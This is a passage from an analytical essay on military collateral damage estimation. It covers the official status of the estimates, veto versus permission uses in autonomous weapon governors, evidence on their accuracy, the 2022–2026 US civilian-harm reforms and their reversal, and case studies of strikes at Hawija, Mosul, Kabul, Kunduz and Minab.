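Another difficulty is that the limit on civilian deaths applies to each attack separately. If ten tanks stand around one village and the limit is one civilian per tank, the weapon may kill ten villagers without anyone asking whether the whole operation justifies ten deaths. The Red Cross commentary says that an attack carried out in many places at once can only be judged as a whole. Programmers could lower the limit as the number of destroyed tanks rises, a kind of adjustment that Zając mentions, but several weapons out of contact with one another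 could not keep a common count.

### The official status of the estimate

The military organisations that wrote the procedures give the estimate a smaller role than a governor would. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders that it is only one input, and that the objectives of the operation, the law of war, the rules of engagement, the nature of the target and the risk to their own forces may each outweigh it. In some situations, though, collateral damage may be the overriding issue. Commanders must hear about the assumptions and errors behind an estimate. The Joint Chiefs also call estimates "perishable", which is a problem for any plan to store them for long.

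The Joint Chiefs add that nobody should read the methodology as state practice in customary international law. Customary law develops from what states do out of a sense of legal obligation, so if US forces always held back at a certain number, other states might argue that the law required it. The Joint Chiefs want to avoid this because the methodology lets the government impose restrictions beyond those of the law for political reasons, such as the sensitivities of a foreign partner. A governor that copied such a limit would be enforcing policy as if it were law, and might keep enforcing it after the policy had changed.

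A collateral damage estimate does not settle whether an attack is proportionate. A High estimate does not forbid an attack, since the Joint Chiefs warn against delaying fire on that ground alone. A Low estimate is not enough to allow one either. For example, if the effects of a strike could cross a border, the target is "sensitive" and needs special approval, even if no civilian is near. Combatant commanders must still apply the estimation procedure when they evaluate proportionality.

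The French doctrine is more explicit. CICDE writes that the estimate gives decision-makers what they need to weigh the advantage against the risk, but does not authorise or prohibit fire. It has five levels, and each higher level requires a more senior officer to approve the strike. When a target fails a criterion at one of the first four levels, the officer responsible for that level cannot approve the weapon, and the analysis moves on. The failure restricts only that officer. At Level 5, someone senior may approve the strike knowing that it will cause collateral damage. The procedure is compulsory, and commanders who skip it risk severe military or criminal penalties.

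An autonomous weapon can follow this model while it has a radio link. Zając suggests that it could send its estimate to a commander, who would make the judgment and reply, even over a link too poor for remote control. Without a link, it can't ask a senior officer and has to treat the estimate as an instruction to fire or hold fire.

### Why a veto differs from a permission

A governor can use the estimate to veto an attack that a person has approved if the expected harm is above a limit, or to permit an attack that no person has approved if the expected harm is below a limit.

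Vetoing a strike requires much less information than permitting one. If a strike on a supply truck would kill 50 people in a market, the harm is excessive for almost any cargo, and the software can stop the attack without knowing what the truck carries. To permit a strike, somebody has to know that the truck is a military objective, that destroying it still brings an advantage, and that no other feasible method would do less harm. An estimate of zero casualties establishes none of this, since a strike on a farmer's truck could produce the same estimate.

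The errors differ morally as well. The legal philosopher Adil Haque, whom Zając quotes, argues that harming civilians is wrong unless it is proportionate, so attackers need a decisive reason to do it. On that view, the attacker must justify an attack to the people it may kill, but does not owe them a justification for holding fire. Mistakenly permitting an attack kills people without a good enough reason, while mistakenly vetoing one gives up a military advantage that the law allowed the attacker to pursue but did not require.

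A veto can still do harm. If the governor blocks an attack on a rocket launcher that is firing at a town, civilians there may die, and so may the attacker's own troops. Or the commander may turn to artillery after the governor blocks a guided bomb, which could be worse for the people near the target. These risks are a reason to let a person override a veto, and probably explain why the Joint Chiefs resist giving the estimate veto power.

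The difference between the two uses also depends on what would happen without the governor. If a pilot or commander has to approve each attack, the governor adds a check to a human judgment. If the weapon proposes its own attacks and fires unless the governor blocks them, then the governor permits every attack it does not block, even if it is called a restraint. Arkin's prototype works the second way, although people choose the rules and priorities beforehand.

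The limit for permitting an attack should also be low, so that anything under it is clearly acceptable, while the limit for vetoing one should be high, so that it stops only clearly excessive attacks. In Zając's tank example, the permission limit would be around one civilian and the veto limit somewhere below 100. Using one number for both would either block many attacks that a reasonable commander could approve or allow many that need a person's judgment. The old American cutoff did not require this choice because it only determined when to refer the decision to someone else.

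A weapon out of contact with its operators must either attack or hold fire in cases between the two limits. Some lawyers think the law permits attacks in this range. Yoram Dinstein, for example, takes "excessive" to mean that the disproportion is not in doubt. Haque thinks attackers are morally required to refrain unless an attack is clearly proportionate. Zając doesn't choose between these standards but believes that the uses he proposes would satisfy Haque's. That is plausible only if the limit is low and the estimate is reliable, since a low limit won't protect civilians if the system estimates one casualty when ten are likely.

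## How accurate have the estimates been?

Nobody has published a test of the estimates against what happened on the ground. Defense Daily quotes *Civilian Casualties: We Need Better Estimates—Not Just Better Numbers* (2018), co-written by Larry Lewis, who studies civilian harm at the research organisation CNA, as stating that the process "has never been calibrated with real world data". Researchers and journalists have instead counted how often strikes harmed civilians, and their figures range from under 1 percent to about 20 percent of strikes.

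A low rate of civilian harm does not prove that the estimates are accurate. If one strike in 100 harms civilians, an analyst who wrote "zero" on every worksheet without looking at an image would be right 99 times out of 100.

### The low figure for planned strikes

The most favourable figures come from *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation*, in which the legal scholar Gregory McNeal reports that less than 1 percent of pre-planned operations that followed the estimation procedure resulted in collateral damage. He attributes the harm that did occur to failed positive identification in 70 percent of cases, weapon malfunctions in 22 percent, and a commander's conscious decision to accept it in 8 percent.

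These percentages are given without the number of operations they cover or the method used to look for harm, so it is hard to know how far to trust them. They may also depend heavily on which strikes went ahead. McNeal cites public statements by US officials that the President or the Secretary of Defense had to approve any pre-planned strike by the NATO-led force in Afghanistan if even one civilian casualty was expected. Planners therefore had a strong reason to redesign or drop such strikes, and most of the strikes that remained probably had few civilians nearby. This screening benefits civilians, but the strikes that passed it provide little evidence of how accurate the casualty estimates are when a house or a market is inside the radius.

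McNeal attributes every incident to a misidentified target, a weapon malfunction or a commander's conscious acceptance of harm, and none to a wrong estimate. The estimate could have been correct in every case, since the methodology assumes the right target and a working weapon, and a commander who consciously accepts harm has been told to expect it. Either estimates never failed when the target was right and the weapon worked, or the people who classified the incidents had no category for such failures.

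A missing heading is the more likely explanation. *Mistakes in War* (2024), a law paper that classifies errors in the US counterterrorism campaign, has separate headings for failures to detect civilians, secondary explosions, and civilians who entered the area after the weapon's release. Lewis also told Defense Daily of "a systematic problem" in which strikes on structures cause civilian casualties that nobody anticipated when approving the strikes.

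### The ground survey in Iraq

The highest rate comes from *The Uncounted*, a New York Times Magazine article by Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal (2017) on coalition strikes against the Islamic State. *The Uncounted* reports that about one in five of the coalition strikes they identified in northern Iraq had killed a civilian. According to Common Dreams (2017), Khan and Gopal visited nearly 150 bombing sites between April 2016 and June 2017, as well as the American base in Qatar where officers make decisions about coalition strikes. The coalition acknowledged civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. The rate Khan and Gopal found is 31 times as high.

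The exact count depends on a distance threshold, apparently the greatest distance Khan and Gopal allowed between a bombed site and a strike in the coalition's records. Transform Defence's *The human tragedies of 'precision' bombings* (2018) reprints the passage with the widest threshold, 600 metres. That threshold gave a sample of 65 strikes, of which 15 (23 percent) killed civilians, at least 54 in total. Khan and Gopal report that the rate stayed near one in five whichever threshold they used.

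If the 65 strikes were a random sample, the 95 percent range would run from about 15 to 35 percent, and even the low end is more than 20 times the official rate. But the strikes came from three areas of northern Iraq, as Airwars notes, while the coalition's 14,000 strikes covered the whole country and presumably included many attacks on isolated positions. The survey is good evidence that the official count was far too low, but its rate of one in five can't be applied to all 14,000 strikes to get a national figure.

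### The Pentagon's own files

Khan later obtained about 1,300 of the military's internal assessments of reported civilian casualties through freedom of information requests, and The New York Times used them for a review in 2021. The military had counted 1,417 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria. The reporters found that officials had dismissed many allegations after little evaluation. They then visited the sites of a sample of cases, some dismissed by the military and some accepted, along with Afghan cases missing from the files. They found hundreds of uncounted deaths.

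This review uses allegations as its denominator, so it cannot give a rate per strike. Intimacies of Remote Warfare, a research project hosted by Utrecht University, says the review found that one in five strikes led to civilian casualties, but that figure almost certainly comes from the 2017 survey.

### Why the rates are so far apart

Part of the gap comes from how people looked for the harm. The Week's *America-led airstrikes are killing a staggering number of Iraqi civilians* explains that the coalition relied mostly on video and its own strike records, and rarely took account of watchdogs that use local news and social media. Aerial video will not show a family under a collapsed roof. The Pentagon's count at the time was 466 civilians killed in 89 strikes, or about five deaths per strike, compared with at least 3.6 in the 15 deadly strikes of the ground survey. The Pentagon's higher average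 would fit a pattern of missing small incidents more often than large ones, though 15 strikes are too few to establish this.

The studies also cover different kinds of strike. McNeal's rate applies only to planned operations that went through the full procedure, which may be a small share of a campaign. The Pentagon asked the research organisation RAND to study the battle for Raqqa, in Syria, and the Pentagon's general approach to protecting civilians. RAND's researchers interviewed more than 80 people and reviewed thousands of pages of strike logs, casualty assessments and other records. They found that the vast majority of air strikes were "dynamic", often called in by fighters on the ground, with little time to reduce the risk to civilians. The Syrian activist group Raqqa Is Being Slaughtered Silently reposted an essay on this work as *Civilian Casualties*.

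Dynamic strikes usually get a quick field estimate, and some get none. Planners made no informal estimate just before the March 2017 strike in Mosul that killed more than 100 civilians, according to documents that Defense Daily describes.

The low and high rates can therefore both be right. If planners prepared 10 percent of strikes in advance (an invented share) and 1 percent of those strikes killed civilians, about 22 percent of the other strikes would have to kill civilians for the overall rate to be 20 percent. The procedure would then work well where people used it in full, but would have little influence on most of the bombing.

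The different definitions of harm don't help explain the gap. "Collateral damage" in McNeal's figure could include injuries and wrecked houses, while Khan and Gopal counted only strikes that killed someone. If they had also counted injuries, they would presumably have found an even higher rate.

### Misidentified targets

McNeal's 70 percent figure is consistent with a Joint Chiefs of Staff footnote stating that "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification". The two claims may not be independent, since both could rest on the military's reviews of its own incidents. Khan reached a similar conclusion from the internal files. According to Intimacies of Remote Warfare, she mostly blames flawed intelligence, confirmation bias and misidentification.

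The share attributed to misidentification may still be too high. An investigator can discover a misidentification by checking who lived in the house that the bomb hit. Deaths in the building next door to a genuine command post are easier to miss, especially if the investigator has only video. If officials miss more of those deaths, misidentification will account for a larger share of the records.

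The estimate fails when analysts misidentify the target, because the procedure counts only people who are not considered part of the target. Suppose analysts believe a house is a command post with no civilians in it, and they estimate one casualty in the building next door. In fact a family of six lives in the house. The bomb kills all six and injures one neighbour. The estimate was right for the neighbours but missed the six deaths in the house. More accurate radii or population densities would not have corrected the error, because the calculation never included the family.

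A governor that runs the same calculation would have the same limitation. On McNeal's figures, even a perfect estimator would have prevented little of the harm in planned strikes. It would not have caught misidentified targets or predicted which weapons would malfunction. In the other 8 percent of cases, commanders already expected harm and chose to go ahead.

### Calibration

Calibration means comparing predicted harm with actual harm over many strikes and correcting the model where the two differ systematically. For example, it can show whether strikes with an estimate of two casualties cause about two on average. The outcome of one strike is not enough to judge its estimate, because an estimate of two may be reasonable even if the strike injures nobody.

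The following numbers are invented:

| Estimate before the strike | Strikes | Casualties predicted | Casualties found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 0 | 90 |
| 1 to 5 | 80 | 200 | 210 |
| More than 5 | 20 | 200 | 80 |
| All strikes | 1,000 | 400 | 380 |

The totals in the last row differ by only 5 percent because overestimates and underestimates largely cancel out. Estimates above 5 are two and a half times too high, while the 900 strikes that analysts estimated would cause no casualties caused 90. Software that permitted any strike with an estimate of zero would have allowed all 900.

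Multiplying the largest estimates by 0.4 would correct them on average, but no multiplier can correct an estimate of zero. Analysts would have to add a small allowance to every zero estimate, here 0.1 casualties, or find out what was common to the strikes that caused casualties despite a zero estimate.

Lewis and his co-authors proposed a study of this kind, which would compare estimates with operational data and look for types of situation in which the model does badly. They stressed that the model could err in either direction. Correcting overestimates of harm would give commanders more freedom to strike, and correcting underestimates would protect civilians. A 2010 Joint Staff study had already called for real-world validation. Lewis told Defense Daily that nobody had acted on such recommendations because the work had no military sponsor or dedicated money.

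Such a study would face several difficulties:

- Strikes rated Low at Levels 1 to 4 have no casualty number, so researchers would have to test the radius instead, by checking how often weapons harmed people outside it.
- Counts such as the 1,417 include only deaths, so investigators would have to find the wounded too, whom Level 5 also counts.
- Commanders reject or redesign many strikes with high estimates. The records would therefore contain few of the cases in which an error matters most.
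- Investigators would have to separate misidentified targets from correct ones. Otherwise they might enlarge a radius to compensate for bad intelligence.

Calibration also matters legally. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* explains that the actual damage is relevant only as evidence of whether the attacker's analysis was reasonable. One bad outcome is weak evidence that an estimate was unreasonable, but a long record of civilian deaths in strikes estimated to cause none would make it harder for a commander to justify relying on another estimate of zero without further checks.

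### What happens after a strike

After a strike, data on how the weapons performed can correct the radii used in the estimate. The technical group responsible for the radius tables reissues them every year, and the Pentagon told Defense Daily that it routinely updates the methodology with weapons and strike analysis. Casualty data could also correct the population densities and casualty factors, but only if someone counts the dead and injured and links them to the original worksheet.

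The military's assessments of civilian harm record some of the information needed to check the estimates. The Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes guidance under which staff decide whether a report of harm is more likely than not to be true. (The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary name since September 2025.) A pilot course in June 2025 also taught assessors how to examine misidentification and collateral effects as causes of harm. It is unclear whether any such assessment has ever changed a density figure or a casualty factor. It is unlikely that one did before 2018, given that year's finding that nobody had calibrated the process.

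Assessments may also become less detailed in a large war. In a study commissioned by the centre, researchers at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which works for the government, concluded that commanders in large-scale combat may need broad assessments of harm across a whole area instead of an investigation of each incident. That may be the only practical choice when there are thousands of strikes, but a total for a city cannot show which estimates were wrong.

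### The reforms of 2022 to 2024

In January 2022 the Secretary of Defense ordered a plan to improve how the department prevents and responds to civilian harm. The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, published that August, had 11 objectives and 133 actions, with a deadline of September 2025. It led to a steering committee of senior officials, specialist staff in the commands, and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains staff and collects lessons. The department also began building a common data platform for information about civilian harm. If staff had linked the platform's records to the original estimates, analysts could have used them to check the estimates against the casualties found.

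The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) turned the plan into standing policy and assigned responsibilities. The Joint Chiefs issued their own instruction on the subject on 31 July 2024, the same date as edition E of the estimation methodology. These instructions are meant to require periodic review of the methodology, but staff could meet that requirement by adding new weapons to the tables, without calibrating the estimates.

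### What became of them

The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the department had mostly completed 7 of the 11 objectives by February 2025 and partly completed the other 4. The data platform was on track for first use on 1 October 2025. Progress had been slow, partly because hiring was difficult and partly because the steering committee took until December 2024 to decide which offices were responsible for which actions.

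In February 2025 the Pentagon's acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army proposed eliminating the centre and rescinding both the action plan and the 2023 instruction, according to Just Security. The next month, *Hegseth cuts Pentagon work on preventing civilian harm* (Ismay and Khan) reported that employees of the Pentagon's policy office for civilian harm had learned that their office and the centre would close.

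Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but the commands and services had already stopped funding the data platform and lost or reassigned many of the specialists, and the steering committee had stopped meeting. The centre shrank from about 40 people in January 2025 to 9 by the end of that September. It still exists because federal law requires the department to operate one, and it has begun to look at existing systems as a temporary substitute for the platform.

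The Inspector General concluded that the department had not fully met any of the plan's objectives and might not be complying with its own policy, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security goes further, describing this as a violation of both the policy and the law. The Inspector General recommended that the department make a plan for complying with the law. The Pentagon's policy chief replied that reviews were under way and did not agree that such a plan was needed.

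The Intercept (2026) reports that, on the day of the Inspector General's report, the top US commander in the war with Iran said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The unfinished database might have helped to corroborate them. A former chief of harm assessments at the centre called the Inspector General's report a "whitewash" that played down the damage.

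Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett argue in *From Promise to Peril* (2026) that the reversal has contributed to more civilian casualties. This is plausible because fewer people now study the civilians around a target. However, the United States has also fought new campaigns in Yemen and Iran, which would have raised the number of deaths under any policy. The casualty rate per strike would help separate the two effects, but the cuts have made it harder to calculate.

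The cuts affected the staff who study harm but, as far as the public record shows, not those who predict it. In August 2026 the Joint Chiefs of Staff still offered the course for analysts, which lasted roughly 40 hours and included 12 hours of practical exercises. The same month, Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reported that the civilian harm programme might be partly restored because of the backlash.

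## Which assumptions have failed in real strikes?

A collateral damage estimate is reliable only if the target is what analysts believe it is, planners know who is nearby, and the weapon sets off no other explosions. Investigators have found each of these assumptions wrong in real strikes, sometimes more than one in the same attack. In most of the strikes below, software running the same procedure on the same data would also have approved the attack.

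### What the methodology leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the limits of the methodology on two pages of the 2015 instruction. These exclusions matter most in real strikes:

- weapon malfunctions, including failures of the guidance system
- transient civilians, whose presence nobody can predict "to reasonable certainty"
- secondary explosions, because nobody can consistently measure or predict the damage, though commanders should "remain cognizant" of the risk
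- terrain unlike the rolling ground and soft soil behind the radii, which includes desert, jungle and hard soil as well as flat open country

The Joint Chiefs also rule out using the methodology for live-fire training, because its assumptions "accept a greater level of risk than acceptable for training". This implies that the military accepts a higher risk to people living beside a wartime target than to people near its own training ranges.

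The effects of blast-driven debris are also uncharacterised, although debris is a hazard in almost any strike near buildings. Investigators did not find either debris or terrain to be a main cause in the strikes below. Both may rarely matter, or investigators may seldom be able to tell their effects from the direct effects of the bomb.

### Errors of model, data and use

When an estimate turns out wrong, the error can lie in the model, the data or how people used the estimate. A model error means the procedure leaves something out or calculates it badly, even with correct inputs. A data error means an input is false, missing or out of date. A use error means people skip a step, ignore a warning or rely on the estimate for something it cannot support.

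A software governor would repeat the model errors and could not detect most data errors. It might prevent some errors of use, since it would not skip a step.

Two questions help to separate them. Would software that strictly followed the procedure have stopped the attack, using the data that people had at the time? Would it have stopped the attack with correct data? In this table, "stopped" means blocked or referred to a higher authority.

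| Strike | Civilians killed | Same data, procedure followed strictly | Same procedure, correct data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouses in Hawija, Iraq, 2015 | At least 70 | Approved | Stopped, if people were sleeping next door |
| Hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, 2015 | At least 42 | Stopped | Stopped |
| House in Mosul, Iraq, 2017 | At least 105 | Probably approved | Stopped |
| Car in Kabul, Afghanistan, 2021 | 10 | Probably approved | Stopped |
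| School in Minab, Iran, 2026 | At least 165 | Probably approved | Stopped |

The last column relies on hindsight, and nobody could have had perfect data at the time. These strikes all ended badly and were investigated, so they show how estimates can fail but can't be used to measure how often they do.

### Hawija: a zero estimate beside an explosives store

Around midnight on 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed warehouses in Hawija, in northern Iraq, where the Islamic State prepared car bombs. The explosives inside blew up and destroyed much of the surrounding area. A Dutch commission of inquiry, the Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2025), reconstructed how the attack came about but found few documents on the collateral damage estimate.

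The first plan, for five 500-pound-class bombs, was apparently rated 5 High, and the coalition's cutoff at the time was zero civilian casualties. Planners therefore switched to one bomb of that class and five lighter ones, whose casings produce fewer fragments. Neighbouring buildings stood as little as 12 metres away, well inside the hazard area, so the target still needed a casualty estimate. The estimate was one civilian by day (the site's guard) and none by night, which made the target 5 Low for a night attack.

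The heavy bomb landed first and failed to explode, a kind of malfunction the methodology excludes. This made little difference, because a fraction of a second later the first of the lighter bombs set off an explosion so large that the pilots could not see the other four land.

The Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026) reports at least 70 civilian deaths from the Hawija strike in an addendum to its report. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that interviewed 119 people affected by the strike, counts at least 85. The US military's investigation, *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), recorded 136 buildings destroyed and 127 severely damaged. It found civilian deaths "probable" and the attack lawful.

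The model error was that analysts calculated the effects of six bombs but, following the methodology, not of anything they might set off. The methodology requires specialist modelling for hazardous plants but not for stores of explosives. US documents obtained by The Intercept (2022) name a shed as "the only collateral structure" that the weapons were expected to affect.

In the same documents, the US chief of targets wrote that secondary effects are "impossible to estimate with any level of accuracy". This is too pessimistic about the physics, though perhaps not about the intelligence on what a target contains. The distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows roughly with the cube root of the weight of explosive. If an analyst knew only that a store held between 1 and 10 tonnes, the weight would be uncertain by a factor of 10, but the distance by a factor of only about 2.2. Planners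 could then use the longer distance, just as the technical group uses the least accurate guidance system for its tables.

They would still have needed an upper limit on the weight of the explosives, and they had none. Analysts had detected homemade explosives at the site about six times in April and May, for a few minutes each time, without recording a quantity. The commission concluded that the intelligence services had missed the large amount stored there and that this lack of intelligence led to the deaths, which would make Hawija a data error. But knowing the amount would not have changed the estimate, because the formula has no input for it.

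The data on the residents were wrong as well. People lived in the industrial zone around the warehouses, and displaced families had increased their number. Residential neighbourhoods formed a half circle around the site. The commission could not establish whether anyone had watched the zone's residents, or for how long. US intelligence had 13 sets of images from December 2014 to April 2015, and only three showed activity inside the target's outline.

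The CIA had noted "the potential for collateral damage based on the adjacent residential neighbourhood". But one of the two Dutch officers who could refuse the mission told the commission there was no residential area within a few hundred metres. The pilots did not know exactly where the homes were either.

If anyone was sleeping in the buildings next door, a correct occupancy figure would have raised the night estimate above zero and made the target High again, even with the explosives left out of the calculation. If those buildings were empty, the estimate of zero would have been right for the bombs, but the explosion would still have killed people in the neighbourhoods beyond.

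In their rules for cemeteries, the Joint Chiefs of Staff already ask analysts to document the pattern of life whenever the casualty estimate is zero. If this safeguard had covered every estimate of zero, someone would have had to write down what the coalition knew about Hawija's industrial zone after dark.

Dutch officers made one correction that software would probably have missed. The plan first set the attack for 21:00. In northern Iraq in June, the sun is already more than 12 degrees below the horizon at that hour, which counts as night under the methodology's default rule, so a program using the day and night columns would have accepted the time. The officers objected that residents go outside in the evening to cool down and that worshippers might walk home from a mosque through the zone, and they had the attack moved to midnight.

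The 2016 internal inquiry by the Dutch defence ministry, as Airwars describes it, found that the Dutch officer who could veto the strike knew the damage could exceed the estimate. The commission judged that the responsible American commander knowingly took a risk by going ahead despite the limited intelligence and the nearby homes. He gave great weight to the people car bombs would otherwise kill. The military's own assessment expected the strike only to "moderately degrade" the group's ability to make such bombs for use in the region.

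A governor running the procedure would have compared an estimate of zero with a cutoff of zero and approved the Hawija strike. Its designers could add a rule requiring a person to review any target with detected explosives near homes. That rule would have applied to Hawija, but it would also apply to most strikes on weapons stores, and the pilots told the commission they had never seen an explosion like this one. If nearly all the reviews ended in approval, commanders might stop taking them seriously.

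### Mosul: people nobody had seen

On 17 March 2017, a coalition aircraft dropped one 500-pound-class bomb on a house in the al-Jadida district of Mosul, where two Islamic State snipers were firing on Iraqi troops. Isler (2017), the US Air Force general who investigated the strike, reported in *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* that the building collapsed and killed 101 civilians sheltering inside and four in the house next door. Witnesses and journalists reported another 36 people there, but Isler could not determine what happened to them.

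The officer who approved the strike expected the damage to stay on the second floor. Later engineering analysis found that the bomb alone should have damaged no more than 16 to 20 percent of the structure, at the front of that floor. But Islamic State fighters had placed explosives at the back of the building. Isler conservatively estimated that these explosives amounted to more than four times the bomb's 192 pounds (87 kilograms). His team found residues of two explosives that did not match the bomb's contents, and a crater away from where the bomb struck.

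As at Hawija, the planners had no figure for a secondary explosion, and they did not know about the people inside. Iraqi troops had held the same front line for three days with a direct view of the house and had not seen any civilians enter or use it. The fighters had knocked holes through the walls of the district so they could move between buildings unseen, and three days of watching showed little about who was on the lower floors.

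Isler concludes that the officer "could not have predicted" that civilians were there, which is a stronger claim than that he did not know. Coalition surveillance had shown fighters forcing families out of their homes in the same district, and those families needed shelter elsewhere. A well-known neighbour had invited them into his house. The summary does not mention whether anyone tried to find out where they had gone.

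A standard density table would not have produced the right number either, because it reflects how people normally live and would not account for 100 people in one house. If the lower floors had 3,000 square feet and the table gave 5 people per 1,000 square feet for that type of house (a figure invented for illustration), the estimate would be 15, but the true number was at least 101.

Even an estimate of 15 might have made somebody hesitate before bombing a house to kill two snipers. Software would have produced that estimate and referred the strike if it assumed that any intact house in a city is occupied until somebody has checked. If it instead treated a firing position as a purely military building, it would have counted nobody inside. Planners made no informal estimate just before the attack, according to documents that Defense Daily described, so nobody had to choose between these assumptions.

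Assuming that every house is occupied would have delayed support for troops under fire, because someone would have had to review each strike on a building. This strike was the sixth of 81 coalition attacks in support of the Iraqi advance that day, and many of the others were probably also on buildings. Isler judged that leaving the snipers in place would have meant unacceptable losses. The methodology also does not limit self-defence, so a governor that copied it fully would need an exception for troops under fire and might have allowed this strike.

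### Kabul: the wrong man, and the children around him

On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, American drone operators followed a white Toyota through Kabul for about eight hours. A suicide bomber had attacked the airport three days earlier, and the operators believed the driver was preparing another attack. When he parked in a courtyard, they fired a Hellfire missile. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. The Pentagon acknowledged that the missile had killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children.

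Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and found no violation of the law of war. He blamed mistakes in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new facts as support for what one already believes). The operators had seen Ahmadi load containers of water into the car and mistook them for explosives.

Misidentification explains why the Americans attacked Ahmadi, but not why they expected to harm nobody else. The seven children killed with him would have been civilians even if he had been a bomber. Said found that a child was visible on the video about two minutes before the launch, though he thought the child was easy to miss in real time. Relatives said children had run out to greet Ahmadi when he came home. An estimate made while he was still driving could not have included them, because the methodology leaves out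 people whose arrival nobody predicts.

Software given the same identification would have treated the car as a valid target. It might have produced a casualty figure for the houses around the courtyard, but commanders who believed they were preventing an attack on a crowded airport would probably have accepted it. A program that only searched the video for people might have noticed the child, because the operators' belief about the car would not have influenced it. However, the methodology includes no such detection step, and the program would also have needed authority to stop a missile launch in the last two minutes.

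### Kunduz: a listed hospital

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz. The organisation counted at least 42 dead, including patients and staff. It had given US forces the hospital's coordinates, and the building was on the no-strike list.

Central Command published its investigation in April 2016. The crew meant to attack a government building that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off early without the no-strike list, and the aircraft's electronic systems then failed, so headquarters could not send them information. After they moved away from what they took to be a missile threat, their sensors placed the target's coordinates in an open field more than 300 metres from the right building. They looked nearby for a building that fitted a spoken description and chose the hospital.

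About a minute before firing, the crew sent headquarters the coordinates of the building they were going to attack. The staff there had the no-strike list but did not notice that the coordinates matched the hospital's.

The data that would have prevented the deaths were correct and available, unlike at Hawija and Mosul. A program at headquarters could have compared the coordinates with the list in far less than a minute. Among these strikes, this one is the strongest case for a machine check, and the check would not have needed an effects radius or a population density.

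The check would have worked only on the coordinates of the building the crew was actually aiming at. It would have found nothing wrong with the coordinates of the intended target or the field. If the program had run on the aircraft, it would have had no list to check against. Its designers would have had to decide beforehand whether a missing list means that no protected site is nearby or that the aircraft must not fire.

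The methodology might not have required a casualty estimate, because it exempts direct-fire guns. The Joint Chiefs of Staff include the types of 40-millimetre and 105-millimetre gun that the AC-130 carried among their examples in the December 2015 edition, issued ten weeks after the attack. If it didn't require an estimate, a governor that ran only when one was required would not have run.

### Minab: a school and old intelligence

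On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli attacks on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a US military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data may have led to the mistake. US officials gave the same account to other news organisations, including The Intercept (2026), which quoted two who called the strike a "targeting error".

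Reported death tolls differ. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* gives 165, while The Intercept reports at least 175, most of them children. Iranian state media reported at least 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a CNN report carried by KSL. These figures may come from different stages of the count, and none is from an independent investigation.

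CNN's sources said that US forces were striking a neighbouring Revolutionary Guard facility at the time. Central Command had created the target's coordinates from outdated information that the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied about a nearby naval base. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which carried a Washington Post report, also describes a probable intelligence error. All of these accounts come from unnamed people describing an unfinished inquiry, so they support old data as the likely cause but don't explain each step of the mistake.

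If this account is right, a more accurate casualty formula would not have helped, because the worksheet omits the pupils of a school that the database shows as part of a military site.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff require schools to be on the no-strike list, which should have protected the school. If the school had its own accurate entry, either nobody checked the list or somebody ignored the result, and software enforcing the list would have stopped the attack. If the entry was missing or gave the wrong location, the software would have found no conflict.

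Checking every school in a country takes time. When staff have no list of likely targets, the Joint Chiefs tell them to start with the national capital, then regional capitals, then other cities in order of size. Protected sites in small towns can therefore be the last to enter the database.

Three sources later told CNN that officials had also ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Pentagon's target-development software displayed these warnings, and the sources said ignoring them contributed directly to the strike. By July 2026, Washington had not released the findings of its investigation.

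If the sources are right, software had already detected the weakness in the data, but officials could set its warnings aside and proceed. A governor that refused any target with expired intelligence would have stopped the attack. It would presumably also have stopped many others planned for the first day of the war, and the officials who set the warnings aside would have had the same reason to switch it off.

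A limit on the age of satellite imagery would not be enough, because a new image does not correct an old mistake about what a building is for. A building may look much the same from above after it changes from military to civilian use. The rule would also need to limit the time since somebody last confirmed the building's use, and software would have to record that date separately from the date of the image.

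Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. Whether it was a legal failure depends on what the officers could reasonably have checked before the attack. The reported warnings are relevant because they would mean the officers knew that the data needed checking.

### An estimate seven weeks old

An estimate that was sound when analysts made it can be out of date by the time of the strike. Just Security describes a coalition strike on a building that intelligence had identified as temporary housing for Islamic State members and their families. Central Command made the collateral damage estimate seven weeks before the attack, using intelligence that may have been even older. According to a Dutch defence ministry investigation, the members appeared to have left by the day of the strike. Two civilian families were moving out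 to escape the bombing of the previous days, and nobody in the building survived.

This appears to be the Dutch strike in Mosul on 22 March 2016 that the Dutch Ministry of Defence examines in its declassified *Onderzoeksrapport 'Mosul'* (2026). The report recommends that the Netherlands get a guarantee from future coalition partners that they will tell it at once about any report of civilian casualties from a Dutch strike. It also recommends that the military consider monitoring local media and other outside sources after an attack, in addition to its usual damage assessment.

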